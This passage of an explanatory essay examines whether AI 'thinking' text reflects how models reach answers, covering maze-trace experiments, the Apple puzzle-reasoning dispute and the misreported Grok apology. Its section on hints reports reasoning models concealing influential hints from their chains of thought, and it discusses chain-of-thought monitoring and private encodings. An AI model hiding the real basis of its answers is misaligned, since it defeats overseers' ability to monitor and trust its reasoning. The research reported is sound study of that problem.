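| "It follows the wording and misses the purpose." | Answers that are literally correct but no use to her | Explain what the answer is for |
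| "It fails when two steps are combined." | Correct answers to each step when asked separately | Ask for one step at a time, or for a short program |

She can find out which description fits by giving the model the number 23 and asking only for the catering cost. If it repeatedly answers £644, it can handle prices per day but has trouble combining the steps. In that case, relying on the first description would have led her to switch to a more expensive model when a second message would have been enough.

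The second description doesn't fit this mistake, because "per day" was in the wording and the model ignored it. It would fit if she had asked for a shorter invitation and the model had cut the address. Telling the model that guests will use the invitation to find the venue might well fix that, but splitting the task into steps probably wouldn't.

Asking a model for one step at a time has limits as well. The models in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* often failed a whole problem even when they had a plan and the answers to its steps. A user may therefore be safer giving the model only the next step and combining the results herself.

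If the model still answers £322 when she asks about the catering alone, she could state that the event lasts two days and that the price is per day. If it keeps making the same mistake, "it doesn't understand prices per day" is fair shorthand, and a larger model is worth trying.

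## Whether a model's chain of thought is thinking

Many AI products now display text that a model writes before its answer, often under the label "thinking". This text, the chain of thought, often helps the model get the answer right, but it is much less reliable as an account of how the model reached that answer. Readers expect it to both help the model and show how it got the answer, as they would expect of a pupil's working in a mathematics exam.

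### From a prompt to a label

At first, users had to ask for a chain of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt or telling the model to think step by step. Such prompts made the model likely to continue with a worked solution, and its answers were right more often when it wrote one first.

Developers then trained models to write such text without a special prompt. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first of these reasoning models to become widely known. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a later reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The model receives a problem and writes a long text that ends with a solution. A program checks only the solution, and training then makes the whole sequence more likely if the solution was right and less likely if it was wrong. A muddled derivation that ends in the right number is therefore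 reinforced as much as a sound one.

DeepSeek had to make the text readable in a separate step. An early version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. The company then trained the model on carefully chosen English examples. Kambhampati and colleagues say this made its solutions less accurate.

Companies now also sell "thinking" and charge for the tokens. Google, for example, offers four thinking levels. DeepSeek shows users the full chain of thought, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show only a summary, so the "thinking" panel in those three companies' products may leave out or change part of the original.

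### Three claims about the text

Someone who calls this text thinking may be making any of three claims:

- The text helps the model reach the answer.
- The text reads as an argument for the answer.
- The text reports the process that produced the answer.

Even critics of the word "thinking" accept that a chain of thought helps a model solve tasks, but text can help without containing an argument. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model could solve a task after writing either an ordinary chain of thought or meaningless filler tokens, but failed when it wrote neither.

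Text can also be a good argument for an answer but a false report of how the model reached it, like Claude's explanation that it had carried the 1. A reader who checks every step and finds it valid has good reason to believe the conclusion, but she still doesn't know whether the model relied on those steps.

### Mazes with the wrong working

A chain of thought that runs to many pages of ordinary English is hard to check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models from scratch on a task where a program could check every step. The models had to find a path from a start square to a goal square in a 30 × 30 grid with walls.

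A standard search method called A* solves such mazes. It keeps a list of squares to explore and gives each square n a score,

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal in rows plus columns, ignoring walls. A square seven steps from the start, three columns and two rows from the goal, scores 7 + 5 = 12. The method repeatedly takes the square with the lowest score and adds its open neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal. A trace records each of these operations in order.

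The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes, each with its correct trace and a correct path. For a second model, they shuffled the traces, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze, but still with its own correct path. They trained a third model on only mazes and paths. Each model had about 380 million parameters.

The researchers repeated the comparison of correct and swapped traces, this time using training mazes with randomly placed walls. The table shows the percentage of test mazes each model solved. None of the models had trained on cave mazes, which have open chambers and loops.

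| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 79.9 | 83.3 | 10.0 |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.0 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| Random walls | Random walls | 56.2 | 89.1 | – |
| Random walls | Caves | 62.1 | 95.4 | – |

The models with swapped traces did better in all four comparisons, though none of their traces was valid for the maze in the prompt. They typically wrote out a search of a different maze, often starting from the wrong square or exploring a wall, and then gave a correct path through the one in the prompt.

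Training on correct traces didn't guarantee valid ones either. When the model trained on mazes without loops solved a maze of that kind, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. For the model trained on mazes with random walls, the figure was 81.1%. The researchers then trained this second model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths, which is the kind of training that produces reasoning models. The share of mazes it solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with a valid trace fell to 43.4%.

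The length of a trace was also a poor sign of effort, and a long stretch of "thinking" didn't necessarily mean that the problem was hard. Harder mazes got longer traces when they were like those in training, but this relationship disappeared on an unfamiliar kind of maze. When the researchers removed the walls around the start and the goal, which makes the problem trivial, the model solved only 5 of 100 mazes and often kept writing until it hit the limit of 32,000 tokens.

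It isn't clear why the swapped traces helped so much. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the proportion approached 100%. They suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one. But a swapped trace still shows which squares are neighbours and how distances add up, and the model without traces had much less text to learn this from.

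### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati's group, which ran the maze study, argues more broadly in a position paper that researchers should stop calling these tokens "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". They prefer "intermediate tokens" or "derivational trace", because neither name implies that a reader can learn from the text how the model works.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the main evidence for "thinking" is that the text looks like human scratch work. DeepSeek drew attention to a passage in which R1 wrote "aha", as if it had suddenly realised something. A person says "aha" because something has changed in her mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state and that "aha" only adds one more token to the text.

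The word "aha" on its own is no evidence that a model has realised something. But the model's internal activity as it processes each token could represent a mistake it has just detected. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to intervene in that activity, as they did with Claude's rhymes.

The paper also argues that the word has misdirected research. DeepSeek took the growing length of R1's chains of thought during training as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati's group attribute the growth to the training method, which spreads the reward for the final answer evenly over all the tokens and so, they say, gives the model an incentive to write more of them. If so, the chains would grow whether or not the extra text was useful.

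"Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!" reaches a more modest conclusion than its title suggests. It argues that the tokens don't have to mean what they seem to mean, not that they never can. A readable passage may simply imitate the human solutions in the training text. The paper advises users to trust an answer only after a person or a separate program has checked it. That works for a maze or a proof. Someone deciding whether to accept a landlord's offer has no such program, and going through the argument step by step may be her best check.

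### From small maze models to large ones

The maze results show that intermediate text can improve a model's answers even when it contains nothing relevant to the problem. This may still be rare in a model trained on billions of pages of ordinary language.

Valmeekam and colleagues tried to find out by repeating the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model about twenty times the size of their own, using traces written in English sentences. On mazes like those in training, the versions with correct traces, swapped traces and no traces each solved at least 98%. On mazes with longer corridors, the version with correct traces solved 99.3%, compared with 76.6% for swapped traces and 78.2% for none. In caves, the version without traces did best, at 61.5%, and the one with swapped traces did worst, at 38.1%.

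The researchers call these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model did far better after training on swapped traces than before the extra training. But training on paths alone raised the scores about as much or more in almost every test, so there is little reason to credit the swapped traces with the improvement. After training on correct traces, the model also produced a valid trace every time it solved a maze without loops. On this evidence, the earlier finding that irrelevant working beats relevant working didn't carry over to a larger model.

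Other experiments with pretrained models give it more support. Kambhampati's group report that models from the Llama and Qwen families answered questions better after training on incorrect intermediate steps than on correct ones. They also cite another group's finding that a model improved at mathematics after training on worked solutions full of wrong calculations. So a large model doesn't always need correct working in its training examples, but it may still use the working it writes.

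Mazes may also be unusually easy to solve without using the written trace. A swapped trace contains nothing about the maze in the prompt, so the model must have found the path from the maze itself. In a long calculation, though, later steps need results from earlier ones, and a model that can't hold those results in its internal activity has to write them down.

Researchers can test whether a large model's answer depends on its chain of thought by editing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, cutting the text short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. The answer depended on the text much more for some tasks than for others.

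### Hints that the model used but didn't mention

A chain of thought can contribute to an answer and still leave out something that determined it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with two reasoning models in public use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the collection of exam questions used in the potemkin study, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

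Suppose a model answers A to a chemistry question, but answers C when researchers add a line in which the user says she thinks the answer is C. The added line evidently changed the answer. If the chain of thought contains only chemical arguments for C, it leaves out a reason for the answer, the user's opinion, and researchers call it unfaithful.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model mentioned it only 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was no sign of completeness. When reinforcement learning made a model use hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

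Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public parameters, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, averaging 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

These percentages are approximate because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Models may also acknowledge some types of hint more often than others, which an overall average doesn't show. In a logic-puzzle study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

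Even an incomplete chain of thought can contain more than the answer does. In Young's study, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, judging by a count of keywords, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The word "suppress" implies more than the count can show, because a final answer normally leaves out most of the working, whether or not the working mentions a hint.

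The hint experiments used large models writing ordinary English, so the main doubt about the maze experiments doesn't apply to them. They show that a chain of thought often omits part of how the model reached its answer, but what it includes may still be true, and the model may still have used it. For example, a model that changed its answer because of the user's opinion could still have used the chemistry it wrote out to rule out B and D.

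This distinction matters to developers who monitor chains of thought for misbehaviour. Even an incomplete report can be enough for a monitor if it reveals misbehaviour often enough. Kambhampati's group think it unwise to depend on such monitoring where safety is critical. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, though the company still relied partly on chains of thought.

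### Text as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers an analogy for what the text does if it isn't a report. A person is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses her memory every ten seconds. In each interval she can read the board, work something out and add one word. She would write down the results she needed later, perhaps in a private code, and someone watching the board could easily misread it.

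A language model is in a similar position each time it produces a token. In symbols,

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(k) is all the text so far, M is one run of the model and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Each run can do only a limited amount of computation. The next run starts from the text alone. (Software usually keeps some earlier internal activity to save time, but the model could recompute all of it from the tokens.) Computer scientists call the information that a process needs in order to continue its state, and here the tokens hold the state.

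Take 47 × 36, and suppose for simplicity that each number is a single token:

| Run | Text the model reads | Computation | Number it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 × 36 | 47 × 6 | 282 |
| 2 | 47 × 36, 282 | 47 × 30 | 1,410 |
| 3 | 47 × 36, 282, 1,410 | 282 + 1,410 | 1,692 |

The model needs 282 in the third run, so writing it down helps. But the text contains only the numbers in the last column, and they don't show how the model got them. It might have reached 282 by adding 240 and 42, or by subtracting 18 from 300. Assuming that the text shows the whole computation is what Levy and colleagues call the misconception of completeness.

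The numbers might not even stand for the values they appear to. Suppose the model adds 10 to every intermediate result it writes and subtracts 10 when it reads the result again. It would write 282 as 292 and 1,410 as 1,420, then give the correct answer, 1,692. A reader would think both intermediate results were wrong and would get 1,712 by adding them. Levy and colleagues use the term "misconception of shared meaning" for the assumption that the model and the reader interpret the text alike.

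We can test whether the text serves as state by changing 282 to 283 before the third run. If the answer becomes 1,693, the model used the written number. If the answer stays at 1,692, the model got there without using the written number.

Nobody has shown that ordinary chains of thought use a private code like the one in the example. Levy and colleagues treat this as an open question, but they give a reason to doubt it. The easiest way for a model trained on so much human language to store information may be in words with their usual meanings. In that case the text would often be true but incomplete. "282" would be a real intermediate result, even though the text left out how the model had calculated it.

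The description fits multiplication better than it fits the swapped mazes. During training, those traces had no connection with the maze, so the model probably didn't learn to store useful state in them. They may have helped as filler tokens do, by giving the model more computation before it answered.

### A limited defence of "reasoning"

Kempt and Lavie would keep the word "reasoning". They define it as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they argue that this can be purely a matter of behaviour. People learn to reason partly by imitation, and a child can use a method successfully before she understands why it works. If imitating the steps lets a model solve new problems and correct its own mistakes, they see no reason to deny that it is reasoning.

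They call the model's reasoning brittle and don't claim that it understands the problem. The model lacks common sense and any experience of the world that could expose an absurd conclusion, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They also find little reason so far to believe the stronger idea that the text puts the model's internal process into words. They agree with Kambhampati's group that the text isn't a dependable report, but disagree about what to call it.

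Their defence depends on the written steps affecting the answer. A model that writes out a search of the wrong maze and then gives the right path has solved the problem, but not by imitating a person who thinks it through. They also say that training rewards models for sound, human-preferred paths to an answer, but R1's reinforcement learning mainly rewarded the answer. Their sense of "reasoning" therefore fits a model best on tasks where changing a step changes the answer.

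A reader who accepts their definition can expect a reasoning model to solve many problems that need several steps, including new ones. The definition doesn't require the chain of thought to mention everything that affected the answer, so she can't assume that it does.

### Why readers trust the text

The label matters because someone who thinks the text is a report will trust it as an explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how such text affects people who can't check an answer themselves. They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

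Each group had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an explanation that argued for the answer, or an explanation that argued both for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
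| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without the chain of thought. They accepted more right answers when they saw it, so the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 47.3% to 41.9%. The chain of thought seems to have helped people recognise right answers but not wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that it made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct, but their figures support this only for correct answers.

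The danger is clearer when people find the chain of thought useful. When people said it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When people said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

People were also poor at telling which text came from the process that produced the answer. They rated R1's own chain of thought as helpful for understanding that process only 56.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the explanations that justified the answer. A different model had written those explanations afterwards, so they couldn't have been a record of how R1 reached its answer.

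The study didn't vary the label, so we can't tell how much of this trust comes from the word "thinking" and how much from the text itself. Its results do suggest that a product could show arguments on both sides instead. People who saw these were the least likely to accept a wrong answer, at 46.9%, compared with 54.2% for those who saw only the answer. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference is about seven judgements, and researchers should repeat the study with more people before anyone relies on this result.

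## The dispute over Apple's paper "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which reported the scores of several reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. The models solved the easy versions and failed nearly all the hard ones. The maker of an AI writing tool, quoted in VentureBeat, declared that Apple had just proved such models "don't actually reason at all". Within days, a reply argued that the tests were badly designed and that the scores gave no evidence against reasoning.

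### Four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles because a model may already have seen the problems in a mathematics benchmark. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, than on the 2024 one, although people did better in 2025. One explanation is that the training text included the 2024 problems. Puzzles also let the researchers add pieces without changing the rules and use a program to check every move.

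- **Tower of Hanoi:** a stack of discs of different sizes has to move from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, with no disc ever on top of a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. Each can slide forward into the single gap or jump over one checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing:** actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
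- **Blocks World:** stacks of blocks have to end up in a given arrangement, and only the top block of a stack can move.

The researchers mainly compared two pairs of models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. In each pair, the first writes a long chain of thought and the second doesn't. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A single wrong move made the whole answer a failure.

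On the easiest puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored zero or close to it. Giving the models the solution method as pseudocode made little difference.

The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models began to fail. The chains then became shorter, although most were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

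### How a puzzle gets longer without getting harder

To move a stack of n discs in the Tower of Hanoi, you move the n − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, then move the smaller ones on top of it. So

moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1

One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n discs take 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution.

The method for solving the Tower of Hanoi is the same for any number of discs, so a child who has learned it on three knows how to do it with fifteen. You move the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. The direction depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even.

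But a longer solution gives her more chances to slip. The last column of this table supposes that she gets each move right 99.9% of the time and that mistakes are independent:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero |

A steady rate of small mistakes can look like a sudden loss of ability. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, as we'd expect if it made a mistake about once in 150 moves. At the same rate, it would solve about 81% of five-disc puzzles and 3% of nine-disc puzzles.

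A steady error rate doesn't explain all of Apple's results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. If every move carried the same risk of error, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both.

Random choice of tokens doesn't explain the failures either. When the researchers made R1 always choose the most likely token, it failed completely at eight discs, so the randomness had helped it slightly.

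### A joke with one correct objection

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors and was surprised by how many people took it seriously. *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) quotes a follow-up paper that called the reply a "compelling critique". In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it pathetic that people were still passing the reply around as if it were convincing. Despite its errors, the reply did contain a correct objection.

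Lawsen's correct objection concerned River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but Apple's researchers had set such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. They have since revised the paper to cover only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The failures on smaller puzzles remain, and the researchers point out that most of the models' failures began at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

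His objection about output limits is weaker. He estimates that writing a move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for twelve discs needs about 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen needs about 82,000, over the 64,000 limit. A model can't list the moves for thirteen discs, however well it reasons. Apple has dropped the puzzles with more than twelve discs, but the models were already failing at eight, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens.

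The first version of Lawsen's reply put the limit close to where the models failed because it assumed that a model had to write out the whole list again at every step. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, he argues instead that the models stopped before reaching the limit. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

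Some of the failures may be due to models stopping early on purpose, but that can't explain the wrong moves Apple's researchers found, typically within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 that ten discs require. If a model had only stopped early, its list would be unfinished but the moves in it would be correct.

Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the checking program accepted any correct one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one that merely works. The prompt in Apple's revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

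### Writing a program instead

Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for fifteen discs. He reports very high accuracy, with answers of under 5,000 tokens, but says he couldn't afford enough trials for a reliable figure. The Decoder reports that Lawrence Chan of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, made a similar point. He thinks a model that explains the method and writes working code has a functional understanding of the puzzle, even if it can't list over 32,000 moves in the required format.

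Shojaee and colleagues reply that they would learn nothing about a model's reasoning from a program it wrote, because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training text. They compare the models to a student who complains about integrating by hand when software can do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands.

Their point about the training text is good. A model may have recalled a correct Hanoi program from a textbook, so the program is poor evidence that the model can find a method for itself. But a correct program also makes it less likely that the models failed because they lacked a method.

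The pseudocode experiment supports this. The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode was a complete method, yet the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. Critics suggested that the models already knew this famous method, so supplying it added nothing. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping and got the same result. However, the Checker Jumping pseudocode only describes trying possible moves and backing out of dead ends, so the model still has to do nearly all the searching. The Hanoi result is better evidence that the models had trouble carrying out a method they had been given.

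### Giving up, or good judgment

People also disagreed about why the chains of thought became shorter on the hardest puzzles. Apple's researchers saw a limit on how far the models' reasoning could scale. Chan called the shortening "evidence of good judgment", because a model that can't reliably list thousands of moves is right to look for another way.

Saying that the model "gave up" or that it "judged the list not worth writing" adds a motive that the researchers' token counts can't confirm. The model's remark about not making the answer too long supports Chan's view, but a model's account of its own behaviour is often unreliable. A better test would let models answer with either a list or a program. If Chan is right, they should switch to programs as the number of discs grows.

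### Replications

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long answers caused the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, it still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with four or more discs and often moved back and forth without making progress. The copies kept writing at length on puzzles they couldn't solve, so the shorter chains of thought reported in Apple's paper don't appear in every set-up.

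Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that made one move at a time, blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the discs, yet they failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact size at which the models failed is uncertain. When the models wrote the whole solution at once, no answer reached the token limit, which is further evidence against output limits as the main cause of failure.

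When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually solved those with two or three pairs and a boat that held two, although the models Apple tested had mostly failed at three pairs. Gemini also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say that puzzles of this size would challenge even people. The puzzles are long, but a boat that holds four makes them easy. Two pairs cross, then one pair comes back to fetch the next, until everyone is over. Each actor stays with the right agent, so the rule is never broken. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, nearly all of them alike. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where the solution is far shorter but leaves little room for error.

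### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a long chain of thought, to solve a much larger Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle had 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

The researchers split the puzzle into single moves. Each request contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. Software repeated the request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, then used the new position in the next request. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more likely to be wrong.

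Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong move wins about once in a billion votes, so the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the model would almost certainly fail within the first 10,000 moves. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. They mostly were, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

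This test and the one by Su and colleagues both had models make one move at a time, but the results were opposite. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, started each request without the earlier history and corrected mistakes by voting, whereas Su's models read their whole history each time and had one try at each move. We can't tell from the two studies how much each difference contributed, but a model that errs once in a thousand moves could not make a million correct moves in a row without some way of correcting its mistakes.

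The researchers had told GPT-4.1 mini how to solve the puzzle, so the result doesn't show that the model can work out how to solve it. Meyerson and colleagues leave it to philosophers to decide whether a model is really "thinking".

### What each side wanted from reasoning

People on the two sides had different abilities in mind, and the tests measured them unequally well:

| What "reasoning" requires | Test | Result |
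|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a long procedure without a mistake | Listing every Hanoi move | Failure from about eight discs, but success at 20 with a supplied strategy and voting |
| Finding the procedure | Writing a program for 15 discs | Success in a few trials, possibly from memory |
| Transferring the skill to another problem | Solving a different puzzle | Uneven: Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 Hanoi moves but failed an 11-move River Crossing |

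Apple's researchers mostly measured the first ability and drew a conclusion about the third. Lawsen responded with evidence about the second and called for tests that can "distinguish reasoning from typing". Both sides could accept each other's scores and still disagree about whether the models reason.

We ordinarily use the word "reason" in more than one of these ways. If a student explains the Hanoi method correctly but gets move 412 wrong, we say she made a slip, not that she can't reason. But if we need all 1,023 moves to be right, her explanation doesn't help, and we'd want someone to check her work.

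Marcus argues in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that people fail at such tasks because their memory is limited, but that a language model doesn't have this excuse because it has gigabytes of memory. That memory mostly holds the model's parameters, though, and the model can't use it to record where the discs are. Without a tool, it can only record their positions in the text it writes.

Marcus also doubts that systems that can't manage eight discs will ever "solve physics". This part of the dispute is about a prediction rather than about words. The prediction is that systems that fail at long, exact procedures will also fail at new and difficult problems, and later results can count for or against it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, took the paper less seriously as a forecast. He saw it as a more thorough example of the trick questions that expose models' failings.

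### The software around the model

The puzzle tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, so the limit of about eight discs may not apply to newer ones. The limit may also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The harness shows the model the current state, carries out the actions the model chooses and determines how much of the earlier text the model can still read.

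The sentence "GPT-4.1 mini can solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs" is true of the model together with the harness that Meyerson and colleagues built. By itself, the model would almost certainly have made a mistake. Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model by itself, when products already combine it with a code interpreter and other tools. Someone who uses the whole product has little reason to. But a developer who builds the model into her own software shouldn't count on the same result without testing it there.

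## How mental words affect readers

In the first week of January 2026, several major news outlets reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had apologised for posting a sexualised image of two young girls. xAI had not apologised. A user had asked Grok to write an apology, and reporters mistook it for an official statement. Critics blamed the habit of describing software as if it were a person. Experiments give that explanation limited support, because changing only the words in a text has had little effect on how much readers trust a system or whom they hold responsible for its mistakes.

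### An apology on request

Around the end of December 2025, people on the social network X were using Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Other image generators mostly work in private, but as *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* points out, Grok posts its output publicly on X. The apology, which also appeared there, began "Dear Community", attributed the image to "a failure in safeguards" and added that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues".

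Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, traces the error to Reuters. Its reporters asked xAI for comment and received the company's stock reply, "legacy media lies". They then saw Grok's post and apparently took it for a fuller statement. Reuters later amended its story and headline, but other outlets had already adapted them. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, CNBC reported that it was fixing the lapses in its safeguards, and the Guardian wrote that xAI "says it is working to improve systems".

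When a company's press officer apologises, we can usually assume that she knows what happened, that someone is looking into it and that she speaks for the company. Grok's post supported none of these assumptions. Some of its details may have been right, since Grok could have taken them from the posts it was answering. But "a failure in safeguards" reads like the result of an inquiry, and Ball points out that Grok couldn't investigate anything. It also couldn't commit xAI to a review.

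512 Pixels' *Grok Gleefully Makes Heinous Content* quotes a second post, generated after another user asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology". It dismissed the image as "just pixels" and ended with "Unapologetically, Grok". Anyone who took the first post as evidence of xAI's regret would also have to take the second as evidence of the company's contempt.

The company's position differed from both. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported on 2 January that the apology came from a user's request and that xAI had stayed silent. When X's safety team finally responded, it didn't apologize but blamed users for prompting Grok to make illegal images and threatened to suspend their accounts, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). People who had believed the headlines were therefore wrong about the apology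 and the repairs.

It is harder to say how much the verb "apologise" contributed to this. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) argues that no language model ever "admits" to anything. Yet the Ars Technica article that said Grok had "admitted" making the images also explained where the apology came from, so its readers had enough information to avoid the mistake. The misleading reports had left out the user's request. Ball adds that the post looked like the official statement reporters were expecting. A forged press release might have fooled them too.

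Ball's other example depends more directly on treating a model as a person. In a copyright case against Google, lawyers for two publishers wrote that Gemini had "confirmed" that it was trained on N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. A person usually knows whether she has read a book, but a model doesn't keep its training text, so Ball argues that Gemini can't report what was in its own training text any more than it can report what was in Claude's. In the complaint, the lawyers also say that Gemini produced quotations from the novel. If the quotations were long and accurate, and Gemini hadn't looked them up, they would be much better evidence than its confirmation.

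### Pronouns in research abstracts

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, tried to measure how common anthropomorphic description is among researchers. They used AnthroScore, a measure that Cheng and others had introduced in 2024. It relies on RoBERTa, the model from the word-overlap tests, which predicts missing words. The researchers remove a system's name from a sentence and use RoBERTa to estimate which pronoun belongs in the gap. The score is

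A = log( [P(he) + P(she)] / P(it) )

where P is the probability RoBERTa gives each pronoun. A score above zero means that "he" or "she" fits better than "it".

In the sentence "The model understands the question", to use invented numbers, "he" and "she" might together have a probability of 0.3 in place of "the model", and "it" might have 0.1. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is 3, so it comes to about 1.1 and the sentence counts as anthropomorphic. For "The model runs on a laptop", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.4, which gives a score of about −3.

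Ibrahim and Cheng examined 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 that mentioned a system, network or model. They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if any of its sentences scored above zero. According to their text, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on language models, it rose from over 40% to 48%.

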